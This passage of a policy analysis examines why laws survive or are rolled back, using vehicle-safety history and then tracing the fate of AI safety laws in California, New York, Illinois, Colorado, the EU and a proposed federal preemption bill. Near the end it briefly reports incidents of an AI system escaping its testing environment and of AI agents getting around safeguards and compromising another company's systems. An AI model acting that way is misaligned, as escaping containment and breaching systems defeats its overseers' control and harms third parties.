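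The groups that lost out also behaved differently. Car makers kept fighting particular new rules but stopped trying to abolish federal standards as a whole. Motorcyclists formed groups such as A Brotherhood Against Totalitarian Enactments and rode to state capitols in protest. They were a minority, but they cared intensely and already knew one another through clubs and magazines. The people saved by helmet laws could not organise because they didn't know the laws had saved them.

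In 1975 the Department of Transportation moved to penalise the three states that had held out on helmet laws. Congress responded in 1976 by taking away the department's power to withhold construction money over helmets. By 1980 more than half the states had repealed their laws or limited them to young riders. Motorcycle deaths rose from about 3,300 in 1976 to about 5,100 in 1980, though more people were also riding. Congress tried again in 1991 with a milder penalty, then dropped it in 1995, in the same act that abolished the national speed limit. Republicans had just won control of Congress after a long absence from power, which is when Ragusa and Birkhead's model predicts repeals.

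One car safety rule also nearly failed, for reasons that fit Patashnik's theory. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for air bags or automatic seat belts before it took effect, when manufacturers still had much to gain by avoiding it. Insurance companies, an organised group that would pay out less if fewer people were hurt, rescued the rule by taking the government to court. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not properly justified its decision, and a new version of the rule followed.

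Helmet and car policies differed in several ways at once, so comparing them leaves it unclear which difference mattered. Helmet laws restricted personal freedom, relied on federal pressure on the states and provoked an organised minority, and any of these might have defeated them. The drinking age helps to separate these explanations. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. This rule also restricted personal freedom and put the same pressure on the states, yet every state had complied by 1988 and the drinking age is still 21. The people who lose from it are aged 18 to 20 and are affected for at most three years, while Mothers Against Drunk Driving has defended the policy for decades. This suggests that helmet laws fell more because the people they restricted stayed organised than because of federal pressure or the loss of freedom,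 although two cases can't prove it.

### Champions and majorities

Researchers have measured how laws fare after the majority that passed them loses power, but they don't seem to have measured how laws fare after their author leaves office. The historical cases suggest that the author is rarely essential to a law's survival. All three senators behind the car safety law had left office by January 1981, yet the law remained. The air bag rule was in trouble within months, but a new president who had campaigned against regulation had taken office at the same time. The episode therefore doesn't show that the senators could have saved the rule by staying.

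A law can survive its champion's defeat, which removes only one vote, because repeal needs a majority in each chamber and usually the consent of the president or governor. Even a severe electoral penalty may not lead to repeal. Democrats lost the House in the first election after they passed the Affordable Care Act, but they kept the Senate and the presidency. Republicans did not control both chambers and the presidency until 2017. By then millions of people had insurance through the law, and the last major repeal attempt that summer failed in the Senate, 49 to 51.

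A party can try to repeal a law for much longer than that and still fail. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, studied the three largest campaigns since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure passed by Congress. Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, was repealed in 1933 after 14 years. The Affordable Care Act survived, and so did a clause in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 that lets states forbid contracts requiring workers to join or pay a union. Democrats called for the repeal of all or part of Taft-Hartley in nine party platforms between 1948 and 1980 and controlled Congress for most of that time. All three disputes set rural states against urban ones, and in each, states could resist or vary national policy.

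A champion probably matters more for preventing quieter reversals, such as a budget bill that removes an agency's enforcement money or an amendment that doubles the size of company a law exempts. Once public attention has moved on, somebody has to notice these changes. A law's author who is still in the legislature has the knowledge and the motive to object. An advocacy group can also do this, and eventually has to in states with term limits.

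A supportive majority in a state legislature protects a law only from repeal by that legislature. In a state that one party has dominated for decades, such a repeal is unlikely, so the main danger to the law comes from Congress, federal agencies and the courts.

### Predictors for a new law

The evidence is strongest for the predictors about party control and age, which rest on many laws. Those about adaptation and organised losers rest mainly on case studies. A new law is more likely to last if:

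- the party that passed it still controls at least one chamber or the executive, and its opponents are divided or have held power recently;
- it has survived its first ten years;
- it has already taken effect, and firms have made investments that they could not recover after a repeal;
- an organised group, such as insurers or compliant firms, would lose money if it fell;
- the people who bear its costs change over time, or have little reason to stay organised;
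- it has no end date and doesn't need new money or a willing state government every year;
- no higher level of government is trying to override it;
- the public has stopped arguing about it.

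## What has happened to AI safety laws since they passed

Governments have so far been more willing to delay or rewrite AI laws that burden many ordinary businesses than laws aimed at a few large AI developers. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before it took effect, and the European Union has postponed much of its AI Act. California, New York and Illinois still have their laws on frontier AI, although the California and New York bills lost their most demanding parts before becoming law. The main threat to all three laws is now a federal law that would override them.

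### California's veto and second attempt

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, developers of these models would have had to take precautions and test whether a model could cause critical harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. They would also have needed independent audits and a way to shut a model down.

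Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024 after AI companies, especially Anthropic, asked for changes. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm occurred. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom objected that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. Wiener replied that the governor was criticizing the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections.

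Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report. Newsom signed it a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow what they have published, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. Developers still decide which tests to run and how much risk to accept. Wiener had again tried to require independent audits, but he dropped the requirement before the final vote.

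SB 53 took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026, and California has since added to it. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Newsom signed SB 813, which has the state certify independent organisations to check AI companies' safety claims. In September 2026 Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend new safety plans, which Mills expected to include outside evaluators. Wiener had predicted in February that audits might return under the next governor, but Newsom, who had vetoed them, moved in that direction while still in office.

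### New York's changes at signing and Illinois's audits

The New York legislature passed Alex Bores's RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

New York governors often sign a bill only after legislative leaders agree to amend it. This gives a governor much of the power of a veto without the publicity. Technology companies had lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against the bill, and in December 2025 Transformer reported that she was trying to turn it into another SB 53. The amended version was close to SB 53. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

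Bores and the Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, kept some duties stricter than California's. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53, and a new state office will oversee them. But the final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, while the original bill would have taken effect 90 days after signing, or about March 2026.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires large AI developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). It was the first American law to require such audits. In Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, the legislators behind the three laws describe them as a sequence in which New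 York built on SB 53 and Illinois added auditors. An idea that failed in one state can evidently pass in another within a year or two, so a list of what each governor removed understates the champions' success.

### Colorado's delays and replacement

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, was instead meant to stop AI systems from discriminating against people in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and health care. It applied to companies that used the systems as well as those that made them, so a local bank or hospital might have had to comply.

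Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024 but complained that it created a complex set of rules and asked the legislature to simplify it. Within weeks, its chief sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, joined Polis and the attorney general in a letter promising changes, according to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*.

In August 2025 Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session. Legislators proposed four rival bills, and more than 150 lobbyists took part, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. The sponsors announced a compromise, but it collapsed almost immediately. Rodriguez told the Senate that consumer groups, educators, labour and business had reached the deal and that the technology industry had rejected it overnight (quoted in Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*).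 The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* blames business leaders as well as the technology industry.

Rodriguez then rewrote the bill so that it only delayed the law, from 1 February to 30 June 2026. It passed the Senate 32 to 2 and the House 48 to 14. Brianna Titone, the House sponsor, took her name off it and urged colleagues to vote no. She said big technology companies "don't want to be responsible" (The Colorado Sun, 2025).

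In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI law. The attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being, and a federal court made that agreement binding. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 law never took effect. The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

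Colorado's replacement law covers much the same kinds of decision but requires less of companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that companies no longer have to run risk-management programmes or assess a system's likely impact. They must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision. Someone who gets a bad result can ask for an explanation, correct false data and request a human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

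These duties start on 1 January 2027, but the lawsuit could delay them because the court's order also covers the replacement law. Business groups were already complaining about the tight timetable in October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" and said "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

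### Europe's postponement

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI. It puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a product's safety equipment. It also has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. The strictest of these apply to developers of the most capable models, who must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

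The general-purpose rules began to apply in August 2025, as planned, but the high-risk rules did not. The bodies that write European technical standards had fallen behind, so companies were still waiting for detailed guidance. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. In November the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws.

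The EU's AI amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), those duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as toys.

From 2 December 2026, the same amendments also ban "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban followed an outcry early in the year, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Legislators thus postponed duties whose benefits are hard to see and added a ban that protects obvious victims and has few respectable opponents.

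### The federal threat to state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which the House passed as part of a large tax and spending bill. State legislators, attorneys general, consumer groups and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a shorter version with the moratorium's main supporter, Ted Cruz of Texas, then backed out in less than a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

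That vote exaggerates how much senators disliked the idea. Once the deal had collapsed, supporters of preemption had nothing to gain by voting for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The White House soon tried to add preemption to a defence bill but failed, as Trahan (2026) recounts in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

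An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to block one. Its results in court have been mixed. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration supported xAI's 2026 challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. The judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how a better-timed challenge to a frontier AI law would end. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that xAI has appealed.

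Congress poses a greater threat because it can override state laws directly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its main terms:

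- Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks, and report serious incidents.
- Large developers would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit.
- Very large developers would have to pay a licensed outside organisation to keep assessing their safety measures.
- The Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
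- States could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks.

The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets, so it seems to cover existing state laws despite the word "new". States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children, and apply general laws such as fraud laws. The bill would therefore remove the kind of state law that has survived so far, but probably spare most of Colorado's law, which the state had already weakened.

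The federal duties would be tougher than the state ones in several ways. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation for each day it lasts. The laws would also cover different companies. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion developing AI over three years would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under SB 53, which requires $500 million in annual revenue. A company with $600 million in revenue that had spent $800 million would be a large developer only under SB 53.

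Brad Carson, who leads both Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Public First, pointed out in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the act would preempt state laws immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. Preemption would have expired after three years under the earlier draft, but the new version has no end date. Carson also feared that loose drafting might override state laws that protect patients and consumers.

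The bill would also let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds that decide which developers it covers. An administration that disliked the law could then exempt companies through a rule that few people would notice, and no state could step in. By contrast, Congress had to hold a vote to loosen the Dodd-Frank bank rules in 2018.

Supporters of a federal law also have a good case. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the sponsors argue for one clear national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules. A federal law would also protect people in states that have no such rules. Whether it is worth replacing state rules with a federal law depends mainly on how well the federal government would enforce the law and whether Congress would later leave it unchanged.

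### What the new Congress may do

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The day after the midterms, Hashim predicted that a stronger bill, with narrower preemption and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, would pass in the first few months of 2027. If Democrats held 56 Senate seats, they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Hashim thought Trump might sign such a bill, because the election had hurt Republicans and AI companies were softening their opposition, but he stressed that nothing was certain with Trump.

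Other forecasts were more cautious. Reuters reported that Democrats were planning many AI bills but that any of them would face steep odds under Trump (*Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, carried by Claims Journal, 2026). In *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, McQue (2026) also expected stiff opposition from the administration. But Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that legislation was much more likely than people thought, because a crisis might overcome the president's opposition or Democrats might attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass.

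Without Trump's signature, Democrats would need two-thirds of both chambers. Even with the 56 senators and 261 representatives that Hashim thought possible, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. That many Republicans are unlikely to defy Trump, so the president's view is the main uncertainty in all these forecasts.

Trahan, who will help write the next version, says she is making the bill stricter. Developers would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents, and the largest companies would have to let independent evaluators work inside them. The government could order specific corrections or pause a model if its developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk adequately. These are a sponsor's proposals, and they may not get the 60 votes they would need in the Senate.

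States may act too. *Tech accountability advocates see opening in new Dem statehouses* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that advocates see a chance of significant gains in 2027 because Democrats won back most governorships and legislative chambers for the first time since 2010. More state laws would also give companies more reason to want a federal one, so state champions may bring about a federal law that replaces their own. After SB 53 passed, a software industry association said Congress should now adopt a national framework, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

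### Few developers or many businesses

The start dates are some evidence that broad duties are more fragile. The table leaves out Illinois, whose law is only five months old.

| Duties | Who must comply | Original start | Current start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Largest AI developers | January 2026 | January 2026 | None |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Model developers | August 2025 | August 2025 | None |
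| RAISE Act | Largest AI developers | About March 2026 | January 2027 | About 9 months |
| Colorado | Makers and business users of AI | February 2026 | January 2027, in weaker form | 11 months |
| EU high-risk rules, products | Makers and business users of AI | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |
| EU high-risk rules, other uses | Makers and business users of AI | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |

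The EU comparison is the most useful because the same legislators passed both sets of rules in the same law. But the number of businesses isn't the only possible reason for the delay, since the missing technical standards affected the high-risk rules in particular. The number of businesses may have contributed indirectly, because rules for thousands of different products need far more standards than rules for a few models.

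How much a law demands seems to matter at least as much as how many companies it covers. SB 1047 would have applied to only a handful of developers, but Newsom vetoed it. The RAISE Act was equally narrow, and Hochul removed its ban on releasing dangerous models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary rules, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

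Governors stopped or cut the most demanding duties on large developers before they became law, so the surviving laws look durable partly because the companies could accept them. Colorado and the EU passed demanding laws and later retreated from them. A fair comparison would count cuts made both before and after passage, and by that standard large developers have also avoided most of the duties they disliked.

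Broad laws give local employers a reason to complain, a political weakness that narrow laws lack. Local employers and the technology industry both opposed Colorado's law, whereas the largest AI developers were divided over SB 53.

### How the predictors apply

Studies of older laws suggest several factors that help a law last. The risk of repeal appears to fall after a law is ten years old, but none of the AI laws is that old. The table applies the other main factors to the AI laws as they stood in December 2026.

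| Predictor | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Colorado SB 26-189 | EU high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party or coalition that passed it still in power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Already in effect | Yes | From January 2027 | Signed July 2026 | From January 2027 | From December 2027 |
| Investment that firms could not recover | Little | Little | Little | Little | Some, in product design |
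| Businesses that would lose if it fell | Certified evaluators, eventually | None obvious | Auditors | None obvious | Firms that certify products |
| Opponents | Few, rich, divided | Few, rich, divided | Few, rich, divided | Many, in several industries | Many, in several industries |
| Threat from above | Federal preemption | Federal preemption | Federal preemption | Court challenge | None |

Party control protects all four state laws from outright repeal by their own legislatures, but Democrats controlled Colorado throughout and still voted overwhelmingly to replace its first law. Studies of repeal mostly concern new majorities that undo their opponents' work, so they are a poor guide to cases where a party retreats from its own law.

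The frontier laws also lack the protection that car standards had, because they mostly require staff time rather than costly redesigns. Even so, repeal might save companies little. The leading developers had published safety frameworks before any state required them, so repeal would not change their work much. SB 53 is probably durable because it requires little that these developers weren't already doing, which is also why its critics consider it weak.

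Illinois's audit rule might build stronger support. Auditors will earn money from it every year and can lobby to keep it, as insurers did for air bags. Companies that have paid for audits might also want their competitors to pay. But if Congress also requires audits, auditors could be equally happy with the federal law.

On balance, SB 53 is the most likely to survive in its own state, and Colorado's replacement law is the most vulnerable to further changes within the state. Federal preemption could quickly reverse that ranking.

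### Outdated rules and serious incidents

AI changes so quickly that a law can be out of date before it takes effect. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators had to add those rules after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

The thresholds in American laws could age just as badly. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years by one trained with 5 × 10²⁵. The new model would be equally dangerous but fall outside the law. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the federal official could raise the threshold by rule, but fixing this problem would require lowering it.

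LawAI, a legal research group, recommends that governments avoid overregulating for now while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they may need later. It calls this strategy "radical optionality". Transparency laws fit this advice fairly well. SB 53 doesn't prescribe tests that might soon be useless, and it requires a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year. The reports the law mandates could also help legislators write better rules.

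The opposing view is that a serious incident would make AI safety laws much harder to remove, as thalidomide did for drug regulation in 1962. AI has already had smaller incidents. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported the FRONTIER Act by citing an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Later the legislators who wrote the three state laws called on companies to slow down together until safety research caught up. They cited reports that OpenAI agents had got around safeguards and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

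Government responses to these incidents have pointed towards more regulation. In September, Newsom ordered plans that Mills expected would extend incident reporting to cases in which developers lose control of a model. Trahan says the threat of AI systems improving themselves is one reason for revising the bill. But public opinion was also moving towards more regulation, so the incidents may only have sped up these steps.

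The record so far supports the second view. Colorado and the EU changed their laws mainly because of complaints about cost, complexity and missing guidance, rather than because advances in AI had made the laws outdated. An outdated law is also more likely to stay in force than to be removed.

A serious incident could persuade Congress to pass a stricter federal law that overrides the existing state laws. SB 53 would then count as a law that failed to last, even though the policy its champion wanted had become stronger and applied nationwide.

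### Rollbacks without defeats

None of these rollbacks came after a champion lost an election. Wiener was in the state Senate when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Hochul cut back the RAISE Act six months before Bores lost the congressional primary. Neither of the EU law's main negotiators in Parliament had lost an election before the postponement.

In Colorado, the law's champions helped roll it back. Rodriguez was a prime sponsor of the replacement, and Titone, who had refused to support a five-month delay, co-sponsored it, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). They may have preferred a weaker law to one that a court might block. This was also Rodriguez's last regular session, so it was the last good chance to shape the result.

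In all three American cases, the most important pressure came from a governor of the champion's own party. Newsom, Hochul and Polis are Democrats, as are the legislators whose bills they vetoed or weakened. An industry that wants to change a state bill may therefore find it easier to persuade one governor than to defeat a legislator in an election, especially because the governor can act before the law takes effect.

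New York has not weakened its law since Bores's defeat in June, and Trahan reports that Hochul wants to build on it. But Bores remains in the Assembly until the end of 2026. Wiener and Rodriguez are also leaving their legislatures, so in 2027 all three states will decide what to do with these laws without the legislators who wrote them.
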